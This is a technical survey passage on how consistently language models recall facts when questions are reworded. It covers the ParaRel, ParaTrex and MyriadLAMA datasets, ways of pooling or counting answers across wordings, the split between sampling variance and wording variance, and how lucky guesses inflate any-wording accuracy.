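ParaRel contained errors that could make a model look inconsistent. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, found that ParaRel listed the SNES-CD, a games console, once with Sony as its producer and once with Nintendo. It also listed the Audi R8 race car and the Audi R8 sports car under the same name. They removed such duplicates, and dropped the "official language" relation because 280 of its 900 entries were duplicates. The cleaned set, ParaRel*, has 30 relations and 21,830 facts.

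They used it to test Meta's LLaMA models and Atlas, a model that looks up 20 passages, here from Wikipedia, before it answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | All-wordings accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48% | 60% | 29% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 67% | 67% | 36% |
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | 75% | 71% | 43% |
| Atlas-base, without passages | 41% | 60% | 24% |
| Atlas-base, with passages | 80% | 74% | 42% |
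| Atlas-large, with passages | 81% | 77% | 47% |

Making LLaMA about nine times larger raised its consistency by only four points. Atlas-base, with only 330 million parameters, was slightly more consistent than the largest LLaMA. Atlas looks facts up, so its results are not closed-book, but it allows an experiment that separates finding information from using it.

When Hagström and colleagues gave Atlas-base the same relevant passages for every wording of a question, its consistency rose from 74% to 79%. With the same irrelevant passages for every wording, consistency fell to about 60%. Even with identical, relevant passages, about a fifth of the pairs of wordings still produced different answers, so the wording must also affect how the model uses the passages.

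Some of the remaining inconsistency comes from the test itself. The list of possible birthplaces includes both Glasgow and Scotland, so a model can give two compatible answers and still count as inconsistent. Some templates produce awkward English, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh", and some objects lack an article, as in "named after Sun". Other questions contain their own answer, so a model can say that Nokia makes the Nokia N9 just by copying the name, and will probably do so under every wording. Hagström and colleagues found that each of these features affected consistency in all the models they tested.

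### Sets with many more wordings

ParaRel has few templates for some relations, and some of them are nearly identical, such as "[X] works as [Y]" and "[X], who works as [Y]". Later researchers used language models to write more. Yang, He and colleagues (2024), in *UniArk*, asked GPT-3.5 for 40 paraphrases of each LAMA template, including five of at most seven words and five of more than 15. They removed ambiguous or repetitive paraphrases by hand and repeated the process until they had enough. The result, ParaTrex, has 1,526 templates for 40 relations, or about 38 each. In a check, 11 people correctly identified 92% of the true paraphrases and about 97% of the false ones, which again came from other relations.

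Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, went further with MyriadLAMA. They wrote five templates for each of 41 relations, asked GPT-4 for 19 paraphrases of each template, and had people filter the results, which gave 100 templates per relation. They also added other names for the subjects, bringing the total to about 6.5 million prompts for 24,643 questions. They added other names for the objects too, so that "UK" and "Britain" both count as right.

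One of the researchers scored 200 templates from each set for fluency and fit with the relation, without seeing which set they came from. On a scale from 0 to 4, MyriadLAMA averaged 3.59, ParaRel 3.67 and the automatically collected LPAQA 1.54. The scorer had written MyriadLAMA's manual templates and may have recognised some of them, but that is unlikely to explain LPAQA's low score. LPAQA's templates for where a person worked include "[X] to meet [Y]".

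Zhao and colleagues score models on MyriadLAMA with a group of measures called BELIEF:

- **Average accuracy and its fluctuation.** They draw one wording at random for each question, compute the accuracy, and repeat this 50,000 times. They report the mean, the standard deviation and the distance between the highest and lowest result.
- **Consistency.** This is the share of agreeing pairs, as in ParaRel.
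- **Overconfidence.** This is the model's average confidence minus its accuracy. For models that write free text, confidence is the share of 100 sampled answers that match the answer from greedy decoding.

For Llama2-7B, another Meta model, accuracy was 33.9% and varied by 26 points between draws when the prompt contained only an instruction and the question. Adding four solved examples in the same template as the question raised accuracy to 66.2% and reduced the variation to 3 points. Consistency rose from 12.7% to 41.6%. Part of this improvement comes from the format of the answers, as the share of one-word answers rose from 48% to 93%. Zhao and colleagues compare answers as strings, so two different sentences do not match even if they name the same city.

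Further training to follow instructions made Llama2-7B less accurate on the same test (59.0%) but much more confident in its answers, so its overconfidence rose from −9 to +21 points.

In BELIEF, a model can be marked inconsistent even when all its answers are right, because MyriadLAMA, unlike ParaRel, allows a question to have more than one right answer. For example, "guitar" and "piano" are both right for an instrument that John Lennon played. Llama3-70B, the most accurate model in the study, scored 82.1% for accuracy but only 46.4% for consistency on the five handwritten templates. Since 17.9% of its answers were wrong, at most 35.8% of pairs could include a wrong answer, and at least 64.2% must contain two right ones. At least 17.8% of all pairs were therefore scored as correct on both answers but counted as inconsistent, so a good part of this model's apparent inconsistency is not a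 failure of recall.

When given no solved examples, Llama3-8B answered 34.3% of prompts correctly. Choosing the best template for each relation raised accuracy to 71.0%, and counting a fact as known if any of its prompts worked raised it to 87.6%. Zhao and colleagues treat the last figure as an approximate upper limit on the factual knowledge the model contains. However, with an average of 263 prompts per question, a model has many chances to give the right answer without having stored it.

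### When a rewording changes more than the words

Paraphrasing can change a question's meaning. One of MyriadLAMA's templates for a person's place of death is "[X] spent the last years of life in [Y]", but people sometimes die away from home. When GPT-4 paraphrased "[X] used to work in [Y]", it sometimes treated [Y] as an employer, and Zhao and colleagues had to tell it that [Y] was a place. A model that changes its answer when the meaning changes may be behaving correctly, so such templates make models look less consistent than they are.

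Clear instructions to the paraphrasing model can reduce drift in meaning. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) asks for questions with the same truth conditions and no new sub-questions, and requires the main answer to keep exactly the same name. But it also asks for different levels of detail, and added detail can help a model find the answer.

LAMA's template "[X] plays [Y]" does not specify that [Y] is a musical instrument. To build ParaTrex, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a description of each relation, so its paraphrases include that information. A model may do better on the paraphrases simply because they leave fewer possible answers.

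Linzbach, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Paraphrases*, measured the effect of such hints separately from the effect of grammar. They started from a simple prompt, such as "Paris is the capital of ___", and added the type of the subject, the object, or both. Clausal prompts give the type in an extra clause, as in "Paris is a city and is the capital of ___", while appositive prompts put it directly next to the name, as in "The city Paris is the capital of ___".

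On the largest part of LAMA, BERT-base answered 27.9% of the simple prompts correctly. Adding the object's type in a clause raised this to 36.5%, but adding it as an appositive lowered it to 26.3%. Each time, Linzbach and colleagues added whichever of several possible types gave the right answer the highest probability. This requires knowing the answer, so the gain is larger than a normal paraphrase would bring.

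Grammar also affected how consistently the models retrieved facts. Of the 6,105 facts that RoBERTa retrieved with the simple prompt, it retrieved 80% with all three clausal versions, but only 54% with all three appositive ones. The results for BERT and a third model, Luke, were nearly the same. An evaluator who used mostly clausal wordings would therefore report much more stable recall than one who used mostly appositive wordings, although both sets add the same kinds of information. Linzbach and colleagues suggest that appositives are rarer in training text and can separate the relation from the missing word.

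Near-copies make a model look more consistent than it is. In MyriadLAMA, BERT-large gave the same answer for 28.8% of pairs of templates derived from the same handwritten template, but for only 11.3% of pairs derived from different ones. It was also more consistent across different names for the same subject (55.0%) than across different templates (15.5%). A set that gets most of its variety from names, or from small edits to one sentence, will therefore give a misleadingly high consistency score.

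### What an average over paraphrases can hide

Different kinds of rewording can have opposite effects, which may cancel out unnoticed if an evaluator does not know which kinds a set contains. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces AUGMENT, a system that produces five known kinds: changed prepositions, synonyms, switches between active and passive voice, formal style, and African American English. It keeps a paraphrase only if it follows the rewording instruction, preserves the meaning and sounds natural.

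The tests covered nine open models on MMLU and on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. For Llama-3-8B on BBQ, rephrasing the questions lowered accuracy by only 0.12% on average, but formal style raised it by 1.92% and synonyms lowered it by 1.6%. The differences were larger within single MMLU subjects. For Gemma3-12B, changing the grammatical voice lowered accuracy in abstract algebra by almost 12%, while synonyms raised it in econometrics by 5.56%. On questions about global facts, paraphrases of no particular kind raised accuracy by 2.44%, but formal style lowered it by 4.44%.

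The result for voice is the least certain, because AUGMENT's automatic checks worked poorly there. In human judgments on part of BBQ, only 43% of the voice changes that passed the checks were valid, compared with 93% of the formal style changes. Some of the drop in algebra may therefore come from bad paraphrases. Chance-corrected agreement between two annotators was at least 0.75 for prepositions and formal style, but only about 0.2 for synonyms. Most disagreements were about whether a sentence sounded natural.

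Chataigner and colleagues tested bias and exam questions rather than the recall of single facts, so the sizes of these effects may differ for factual recall. Tests of factual recall should still record the kind of each rewording and report results by kind as well as on average. Otherwise, a set with 15 synonym changes and two changes of sentence structure will mostly measure sensitivity to synonyms.

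### Results on more recent models

Newer models still change their answers when questions are reworded. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) paraphrased multiple-choice questions and found that, on average, models gave the same answer under every paraphrase for 70% to 85% of questions, and two to four different answers for the rest. These figures are not comparable with the 61% for BERT-large on ParaRel, which measures agreement between pairs of wordings and involves much longer lists of possible answers.

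Some studies start with questions that a model answers correctly in the original wording. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) focuses on cases where the model then fails on a paraphrase, and Faghih and colleagues find even more instability when they select questions this way. These failures matter to users, but the selection exaggerates the harm done by rewording, because a correct answer can only stay correct or become wrong, and some of the original answers were lucky guesses. A fair comparison also counts questions that the model gets wrong in the original wording but right when paraphrased.

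Calderon and colleagues compared four pairs of question versions on 13 models, with and without extra reasoning before the answer. Phrasing made no significant difference in any of the 104 comparisons after correction for the number of tests. This is good evidence that neither version in a pair was much harder than the other, but it does not show that the models gave the same answer to both.

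## How are answers to many wordings combined into one score?

After asking about each fact in many wordings, an evaluator can either count the right answers or pool the model's probabilities for each candidate answer across the wordings and grade only the candidate with the highest pooled probability. The two methods can give the same model quite different scores.

### Counting grades

Suppose a test covers N facts, and let rᵢ be the share of wordings under which the model gets fact i right. Evaluators compute four accuracies from these shares. The last column gives the results for a model that gets one fact right under all ten wordings, a second under six and a third under one.

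| Score | Formula | What it estimates | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | (1/N) Σ rᵢ | The chance of a right answer to a random fact in a random wording | 17/30 = 57% |
| Majority accuracy | Share of facts with rᵢ > 1/2 | How many facts the model usually gets right | 2/3 = 67% |
| Any-wording accuracy | Share of facts with rᵢ > 0 | How many facts at least one tested wording brings out | 3/3 = 100% |
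| All-wordings accuracy | Share of facts with rᵢ = 1 | How many facts the model gets right however the evaluator asks | 1/3 = 33% |

The same thirty answers can score anywhere from 33% to 100% depending on the rule used to combine them, so a figure for "accuracy over paraphrases" means little unless the evaluator names the rule. Average accuracy always lies between the all-wordings and any-wording figures, but very different patterns of answers can produce the same average. A model that gets the three facts right under 6, 6 and 5 wordings also averages 57%, yet its all-wordings accuracy is zero.

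Adding wordings of the same kind as the existing ones does not change the expected average accuracy. Adding any wording can only lower all-wordings accuracy, which requires a correct answer to every wording. It can only raise any-wording accuracy, which requires just one correct answer, partly because the model gets more chances to guess correctly.

Majority accuracy also depends on whether the evaluator takes the most common answer or the most common grade. If four wordings produce "Paris" and the other six produce six different wrong cities, Paris is the most common answer, but the model is marked wrong on that fact under majority grading because six of the ten answers are wrong. Finding the most common answer requires no answer key, so an ordinary user could do it too.

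### Combining probabilities

For a fact with m wordings q₁ to qₘ, the two usual pooled scores average either the probabilities of an answer a or their logarithms:

S(a) = (1/m) Σⱼ P(a | qⱼ)  or  S(a) = (1/m) Σⱼ log P(a | qⱼ)

Averaging logarithms is the same as taking the geometric mean of the probabilities. BERT's answers about DirectX, converted from log probabilities, show that the choice can decide the result:

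| Wording | "Microsoft" | "Intel" |
|---|---|---|
| DirectX is developed by ___ | 11.0% | 34.6% |
| DirectX is created by ___ | 10.8% | 10.0% |
| ___ released the DirectX | 17.0% | below 4.1% |
| Mean of the probabilities | 12.9% | at least 14.9% |
| Geometric mean | 12.6% | below 11.3% |

Intel has the higher ordinary mean because one wording gives it a high probability. Microsoft has the higher geometric mean because it is fairly probable under every wording, while Intel is improbable under the last one. A drawback of averaging logarithms is that one bad wording that gives the right answer almost no probability can make its score very low, however well it does under the others.

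Pooling can also produce an answer that the model never gives to any single wording. For example, a model might assign the right answer a probability of 0.30 under each of three wordings. Under each wording, it also assigns 0.40 to one of three wrong answers, a different one each time, and 0.10 to each of the other two. The model is wrong every time, so its any-wording accuracy for this fact is zero. But the right answer has a mean probability of 0.30 and each wrong one has 0.20, so the pooled answer is correct.

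Average accuracy measures how often people get a correct answer when each asks once in their own words, while pooled accuracy measures how often someone could get one by asking in every wording and combining the answers. Reporting pooled accuracy as an average would make the model look more reliable than it is for people who ask only once.

### Learning which prompts to trust

Jiang and colleagues made an early attempt to pool factual answers with LPAQA, their prompt collection. They collected prompts for each of 41 relations in LAMA in two ways. First, they searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and the object of a known fact and kept the words that connected them, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" became "[X] was born in [Y]". When the connecting words were not between the subject and object, they used grammatical analysis to find them, which turned "The capital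 of France is Paris" into "capital of [X] is [Y]".

The second way Jiang and colleagues produced new wordings was to translate a prompt into German and back. They generated seven German versions and translated each into seven English versions, then kept those of the 49 candidates to which the translation models assigned the highest probability. They used up to 40 mined or paraphrased prompts per relation.

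They then scored each possible object y for a subject x with a weighted average of log probabilities:

s(y) = Σⱼ wⱼ log P(y | x, tⱼ)

Here tⱼ is a prompt, wⱼ is its weight, and the weights sum to 1. In the uniform version, the K most accurate prompts each get a weight of 1/K. In the learned version, training chooses the weights for each relation to maximize the probability of the correct objects. Both versions use a separate set of known facts, about 950 per relation on average, to rank or weight the prompts.

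The following accuracies are for mined prompts together with LAMA's handwritten ones:

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common object | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten prompt | 31.1% | 32.3% |
| Best single prompt | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Best three, equal weights | 35.9% | 40.6% |
| Best five, equal weights | 35.1% | 38.4% |
| Learned weights | 39.6% | 43.9% |
| Right under any prompt | 52.6% | 56.1% |

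BERT-base gained 8.5 points over the handwritten prompts, nearly all of it from combining prompts. BERT-large gained 11.6 points, but 7.1 came from replacing the handwritten prompt with a better one. Weighting the prompts equally helped less, and five prompts did worse than three for both models, probably because the extra prompts were worse. In a separate comparison on mined prompts, averaging logarithms worked better than averaging probabilities.

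The gain is smaller when rare objects count as much as common ones. Jiang and colleagues also computed accuracy for each distinct object and averaged the results, which reduces the score of the program that always picks the most common object to 2.2%. On this measure, BERT-base's score rose only from 22.8% to 26.6%. Common objects appear more often in the training facts, so the learned weights favour prompts that work for them. The learned weights also clearly beat the handwritten prompts on a harder version of LAMA that leaves out facts a model can guess from the names.

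Many of LPAQA's prompts are not paraphrases of each other. For a person's religion, training gave a weight of 0.615 to "[X] who converted to [Y]", 0.190 to "[Y] tirthankara [X]" and 0.110 to "[Y] dedicated to [X]". A tirthankara is a spiritual teacher in Jainism, so the second prompt strongly suggests Jainism as the answer. Because the prompts differ in meaning, LPAQA's gains are weak evidence about how BERT responds to different wordings of the same question.

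Prompt weights transferred between models. With weights trained on BERT-large, BERT-base reached 40.1% accuracy, slightly more than with its own. In most other cases, using another model's weights lowered accuracy a little, so some prompts are better for several models, and the rest of the benefit from weighting is specific to one model.

### Pooling without training facts

Learned weights are useless for a relation with no training facts. In *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2023) tried a method that needs no training facts. Test-time augmentation comes from image recognition, where a program classifies several altered copies of a picture, such as a mirror image, and combines the results. Kamoda and colleagues altered the wording of questions instead and combined the answers. They used 12,500 facts from 25 relations, leaving out facts with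 more than one possible object.

Software turned each question into 30 prompts, including the original. It replaced words with synonyms, translated the question into five languages and back, and removed common words such as "is". The model then generated up to ten answers per prompt, and the evaluator added up the probabilities of identical answers:

s(y) = Σⱼ P(y | qⱼ)

For a fixed set of prompts, this sum ranks the answers in the same order as their mean probability. Using the sum raised accuracy for three of the seven models tested (T5-Small, T5-3B and T0_3B) and lowered it for the other four (T5-Large, T5-11B and both FLAN-T5 models). All seven are Google T5 models or derived from them.

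In one case, the method failed on a question about where the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer is buried. T5-11B correctly answered "Heidelberg" to the original question, but the 30 prompts produced 18 different answers, including "Erlangen, Germany" seven times and "Heidelberg" only four times. The software's synonym replacement had produced "Accordingly is Hans-Georg Gadamer buried?", and translation into Japanese and back had produced a question beginning "Where are the goodly places?" Because the method adds up only identical strings, it also counts "Erlangen" and "Erlangen, Germany" as different answers, which brings back surface-form competition.

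Kamoda and colleagues blamed the poor prompts. When they used paraphrases written by GPT-3 instead and dropped one relation that is hard to rephrase, pooling helped every T5 model except the largest, T5-11B. They made both changes at once, so the better paraphrases may not account for all of the improvement. The lack of improvement for T5-11B also remains unexplained.

Pooling had a more consistent effect on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Kamoda and colleagues measured confidence as the winning answer's share of the total score. Pooling brought confidence closer to accuracy in all four T5 models they compared, with fewer wrong answers at high confidence. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) also found in *Mapping from Meaning* that sampling answers across paraphrases improved calibration without lowering accuracy. Comparing wordings is the only way to detect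 when a model is very confident in its answer to one wording and equally confident in a different answer to another.

### Pooling one token at a time

Guo, Zhao and Yoshinaga, in *Rephrasing to Remember* (2026), combine wordings while the model is still writing its answer. Their method, SELF-COLLAB, works as follows:

1. The model writes up to two paraphrases of the question.
2. It reads the original and each paraphrase separately and computes the next-token probabilities for each.
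3. The method averages these probabilities and picks the most probable token.
4. It adds this token to the answer under every wording and repeats steps 2 to 4 until the answer ends.

All the wordings produce a single shared text, so there are no separate finished answers to match. But the answer for every wording also has to start with the same early tokens, even if some wordings would have produced a different opening on their own.

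Guo and colleagues tested five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on 200 questions from MyriadLAMA. The table gives their results with five solved examples in the prompt. The middle column is the average accuracy when the model answers each paraphrase separately.

| Model size (parameters) | Original wording | Paraphrases, separately | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 27.0% | 15.3% | 12.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 36.5% | 35.9% | 31.0% |
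| 4 billion | 36.0% | 34.9% | 37.5% |
| 8 billion | 39.0% | 35.5% | 38.5% |
| 14 billion | 36.5% | 37.4% | 46.0% |

Pooling answers across paraphrases raised the largest model's accuracy by almost ten points, even though each paraphrase asked separately did only about as well as the original wording. Pooling cut the smallest model's accuracy by more than half. Small models often wrote meaningless paraphrases or copied the solved examples, and the answers to these bad paraphrases were included in the pooled result.

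Pooling improved accuracy in all ten comparisons on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, but lowered it in four of ten on MyriadLAMA. Guo and colleagues nevertheless call the gains consistent. With 200 questions, a score near 37% has a margin of error of about seven points, and the 4-billion-parameter model's gain amounts to three questions. The work was published without peer review.

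Another experiment used sets of five ready-made paraphrases from MyriadLAMA and checked how many the model answered correctly individually. With three correct, pooling gave the right answer in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the model. With two correct, it did so in 54% to 67% of cases. With none correct, it still did so in 4% or 5% of cases, all of which would count as failures if the score were based on the number of correct answers. Pooling apparently helps most when the wrong answers differ between wordings, because then only the right answer accumulates support.

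### What a stable score can hide

*Same Question, Different Answers* applies the counting rules to newer models. Faghih and colleagues took questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA (whose questions invite common misconceptions) and two math tests, GSM8K and MATH-500. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, following hints such as "reorder the clauses" or "sound formal".

Paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original were discarded as near-copies. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same thing, and a second model checked that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. Five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic judgments in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. The main pattern on GSM8K did not change under a stricter check with a second language model as judge.

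Four language models graded the factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A grade stood only if at least three of the four models agreed, including both OpenAI models. The majority vote counts these grades across a question's wordings. The last column of the table gives the share of questions whose majority grade differed from the grade for the original wording. All figures are for SimpleQA.

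| Model | Original | Average | Majority | Any wording | All wordings | Grade changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 37.4% | 38.4% | 49.2% | 25.0% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 17.4% | 16.3% | 31.0% | 7.6% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.7% | 15.2% | 15.1% | 22.5% | 8.4% | 6.9% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 4.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 8.7% | 1.6% | 15.0% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 21.8% |

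Majority voting moved GPT-4.1's accuracy by only 0.1 point, but it changed the grade on 13.9% of questions. The vote turned 11.3% of the originally correct answers into failures (4.3% of all questions) and 7.2% of the original failures into correct answers (4.4% of all questions). The other grade changes, on about 5% of questions, were between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which doesn't affect accuracy.

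For weak models, nearly all the changes in grade are between a wrong answer and no answer. Qwen-3 1.7B was right on about 1% of questions, yet its grade varied between paraphrases on 47%. Its any-wording accuracy is 2.4% and its all-wordings accuracy is 0.3%, so it was right under some wordings and not others on only about 2% of questions. On almost all the other questions where its grade varied, it must have guessed wrongly under some wordings and declined to answer under others. That variation is prompt sensitivity, but it cannot come from the model recalling the right answer under only some wordings.

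The exact amount of variation is uncertain. Faghih and colleagues report 29.7% for GPT-4.1 and 47.2% for Qwen-3 1.7B, but their breakdown by whether the original answer was right implies about 39% and 61%. Perhaps only one of the two counts includes the original wording. Their all-wordings figures for GSM8K are also inconsistent, with GPT-4.1 at 70.0% in one place and 87.2% in another.

A model's average accuracy can also change with how often it answers, even if its factual knowledge stays the same. GPT-4o left 55.8% of the original questions and 63.6% of the paraphrases unanswered. Its accuracy fell from 19.8% to 17.4%, but its share of wrong answers also fell, from 24.4% to 19.1%. Among the questions it attempted, accuracy rose from about 45% to 48%. GPT-4o may have been more cautious with the paraphrases, so the lower average doesn't show that they made the facts harder to recall.

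GPT-4.1's results are harder to explain this way. It answered 49.2% of SimpleQA questions correctly under at least one wording but 25.0% under every wording, a difference of 24 points, and it rarely declined to answer. On TruthfulQA, the two figures were 85.7% and 58.5%, a difference of 27 points. Faghih and colleagues, like Zhao and colleagues, treat the any-wording figure as an approximate upper bound on what the model knows, although it includes lucky guesses.

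Larger Qwen-3 models were generally more stable, and letting the models reason before answering helped on average across the four datasets. On SimpleQA, however, reasoning did not reliably help. It lowered the share of changed grades from 21.8% to 13.7% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model but raised it from 15.0% to 20.5% for the 32-billion-parameter model. These comparisons are rough because the runs with reasoning covered fewer questions.

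### Separating wording from chance

Faghih and colleagues used one deterministic answer per wording. Many evaluators sample answers instead, so an answer can change either because the wording changed or because the model drew a different answer by chance.

Suppose a model is tested on two facts, each in ten wordings. It gets fact A right in half of its samples under every wording. It gets fact B right every time under five of the wordings and never under the other five, so its average accuracy is 50% on both facts. With one sample per wording, the model always gets exactly five answers right on fact B. On fact A, it averages five and gets exactly five about a quarter of the time. An evaluator who sees five right answers out of ten therefore cannot tell whether the fact is like A or like B.

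Repeating each question makes the difference plain. Five samples per wording might give these numbers of right answers:

| Wording | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Fact B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Even two samples per wording would usually be enough to tell the two facts apart. The samples in each pair always agree for fact B but agree only half the time for fact A, so the chance that all ten of fact A's pairs agree is 1 in 1,024.

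A standard formula from statistics expresses this difference as a split of the variance. Let pⱼ be the probability of a right answer under wording j, and let μ be the average of these probabilities. If a right answer counts as 1 and any other as 0, the variance of a single answer in a random wording is:

μ(1 − μ) = average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) + variance of pⱼ

The first term on the right is the variance from sampling chance, and the second is the variance from wording. Both facts have a total variance of 0.25, but it comes entirely from sampling chance for fact A, because pⱼ is 0.5 for every wording, and entirely from wording for fact B, because pⱼ is always 0 or 1.

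The split also determines what repetition can achieve. If an evaluator draws m wordings at random and takes k samples of each, the variance of the resulting average is:

(variance of pⱼ)/m + (average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ))/(mk)

*Beyond the Singular* (2025) derives a formula of the same form for a whole benchmark, with questions in place of wordings. More samples reduce only the sampling term. If an evaluator asks about fact B fifty times in one wording, the result is either 0% or 100%, and another fifty samples won't change it.

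The observed spread between wordings overestimates the wording effect because each wording's score depends partly on chance. In the table, fact A's scores range from 1 to 4 out of 5 although the true probability is the same for every wording. With k samples per wording, this noise adds the average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/k to the expected spread, and the evaluator has to subtract it. With only one sample per wording, the evaluator cannot estimate this amount.

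*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports an experiment with this design. Four models answered questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K in seven wordings, with five sampled answers per wording at a temperature of 0.7. (Temperature controls how random the sampling is.) In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording.

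On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 8B's repeated answers to one wording of a question differed 6.6% of the time, and its answers to different wordings differed 17.2% of the time. Under the formula above, the first rate is twice the sampling term and the second is twice the total variance, both averaged over questions. Wording therefore accounts for about 62% of the variation (1 − 6.6/17.2), and sampling for the rest. The study concludes that repeating one prompt underestimates what a model can get right at least once and overestimates how reliably it answers correctly when people rephrase.

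The shares of variance due to the prompt and to repeated sampling depend heavily on the task and on what the evaluator measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in originality to the prompt and 11% to repeated sampling. For fluency, the figures are 4% and 34%. An evaluator who takes one sample per prompt would wrongly attribute much of that 34% to the prompt or the model.

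Setting the temperature to zero removes sampling chance but hides the size of differences in probability. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 51% under five wordings and 49% under the other five, with a single wrong answer taking the rest. Sampling would show a pattern very close to fact A. Deterministic decoding would give five right answers and five wrong ones, as with fact B. The changes in the results of Faghih and colleagues are real effects of wording, but with one deterministic answer per wording, a change could reflect either a large shift in probability or a tiny one.

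For a whole test, the choice of facts adds a third source of variance, which shrinks only as the evaluator adds facts. If all facts of a relation share the same templates, an overly hard template lowers all their scores, and adding facts doesn't average this out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes this random variation from fixed choices such as the temperature, the model and the scoring method. Adding questions, wordings or samples cannot average out the effect of a fixed choice, such as an overly strict grader.

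An evaluator with a limited budget has to choose between more wordings and more samples per wording. With fifty answers per fact, sampling fifty wordings once each gives the most precise average but can't distinguish fact A from fact B. Sampling twenty-five wordings twice each can distinguish them, but it raises the standard error of fact B's average from 7 points to 10.

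## When is a right answer under some wordings only a guess?

Faghih and colleagues treat a right answer under even one of many wordings as strong evidence that the model has the fact. They argue that a model answering in its own words has so many possible strings to choose from that it will very rarely hit the right one by chance. Even if a model narrows the capital of France down to cities, it still has thousands to choose from. Calderon and colleagues similarly call a fact encoded after one success, but they count it as known only if the model answers every question about it correctly.

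The argument depends on how often a model guesses right. Suppose a model lacks a fact and has a probability g of guessing it under each wording. If the guesses are independent, the probability of at least one right answer over m wordings is 1 − (1 − g)^m:

| Guess rate per wording | 10 wordings | 20 wordings | 263 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 23% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 93% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | almost 100% |

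If a question has ten wordings and the guess rate is 0.1%, Faghih and colleagues are right and chance hardly matters. At a guess rate of 5%, a model with no knowledge would have an any-wording accuracy of 40%. The last column uses MyriadLAMA's average number of prompts per question.

The guess rate varies greatly between relations. A model doesn't choose evenly among the world's thousands of cities, and Paris is the obvious guess for almost any question about a French city. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, tested LAMA with a simple program instead of a language model. The program always gives a relation's most common object in a separate set of training facts. It was right for 0.2% of facts about capitals, where each object belongs to one subject, and for 23.2% in relations such as place of birth, where many subjects share an object. In LAMA's "continent" relation,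 72% of the answers are Antarctica. A country of origin is much easier to guess than a spouse, because a few countries cover many subjects and hardly any two people share a spouse.

The subject's name can make guessing easier still. A second program from Zhong and colleagues also learned which words in a name go with which objects. Its accuracy was 62.0% for manufacturers, against 8.9% for the first program, because names like "BMW M Coupe" include the manufacturer. For "member of", accuracy rose from 2.2% to 59.6%, partly because organisations with "football" in their names tend to belong to FIFA.

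The formula also assumes that the model guesses independently under each wording, but models often repeat the same answer. Suppose a model names the same city for every subject under all ten wordings, and that city is right for 5% of the subjects. Any-wording accuracy is then only 5%, but all-wordings accuracy is also 5%, so these scores can't distinguish the lucky guesses from well-stored facts. If the model instead spreads its guesses over 20 equally likely answers and never repeats one, ten wordings cover half of them, and any-wording accuracy is 50%.

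Blind guessing is unlikely to explain much of GPT-4.1's 49.2% any-wording accuracy on SimpleQA, because Qwen-3 1.7B often guessed at these questions and reached only 2.4%. A stronger model guesses better, so 2.4% is not a firm limit. The role of guessing is less clear on TruthfulQA. Qwen-3 0.6B got none of the SimpleQA questions right in their original wording but 20.4% of the TruthfulQA ones, either because those facts are better known or because the answers are easier to guess.

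### Guessing from a list

Repeated sampling raises the same issue on a larger scale. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) counted a problem as solved if any of a model's sampled answers was right. Pythia-160M, a very small open model, solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) asked how much of such a gain could come from guessing.

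Yona and colleagues' baseline, TrainCounts, guesses without using the question. For k attempts, it gives the k most common answers in the test's training data, which for MATH begin with 2, 1 and 3. All eight Pythia models did worse than this baseline. Yona and colleagues also read ten solutions in which the largest Pythia model had reached the right answer, and found faulty reasoning in nine.

Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved 97% of the MATH problems with 1,000 samples, compared with 73% for the list of common answers. But ten samples from the model followed by 990 common answers still solved 91%. Yona and colleagues suspect that a model either knows an answer and gives it within a few attempts, or can do little better than an informed guess.

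They also tested factual recall with 128 questions from EntityQuestions, which covers 24 relations. With enough attempts, the list did better than all four Gemma and Gemini models. On individual relations, the list did better than Gemini Flash for country of origin and for the position a sports player plays, which has only 52 distinct answers in the training data. Sampling from Gemini Flash did better for spouses and for children, the relation with the most distinct answers (9,608).

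These results come from up to 1,000 samples of one prompt, so they don't show how much guessing inflates a score over ten paraphrases. The list is also a demanding baseline, because it never repeats an answer and a model often does. Still, an evaluator can use the same comparison for paraphrases. Yona and colleagues rescale a model's score A against the baseline's score B:

(A − B) / (1 − B)

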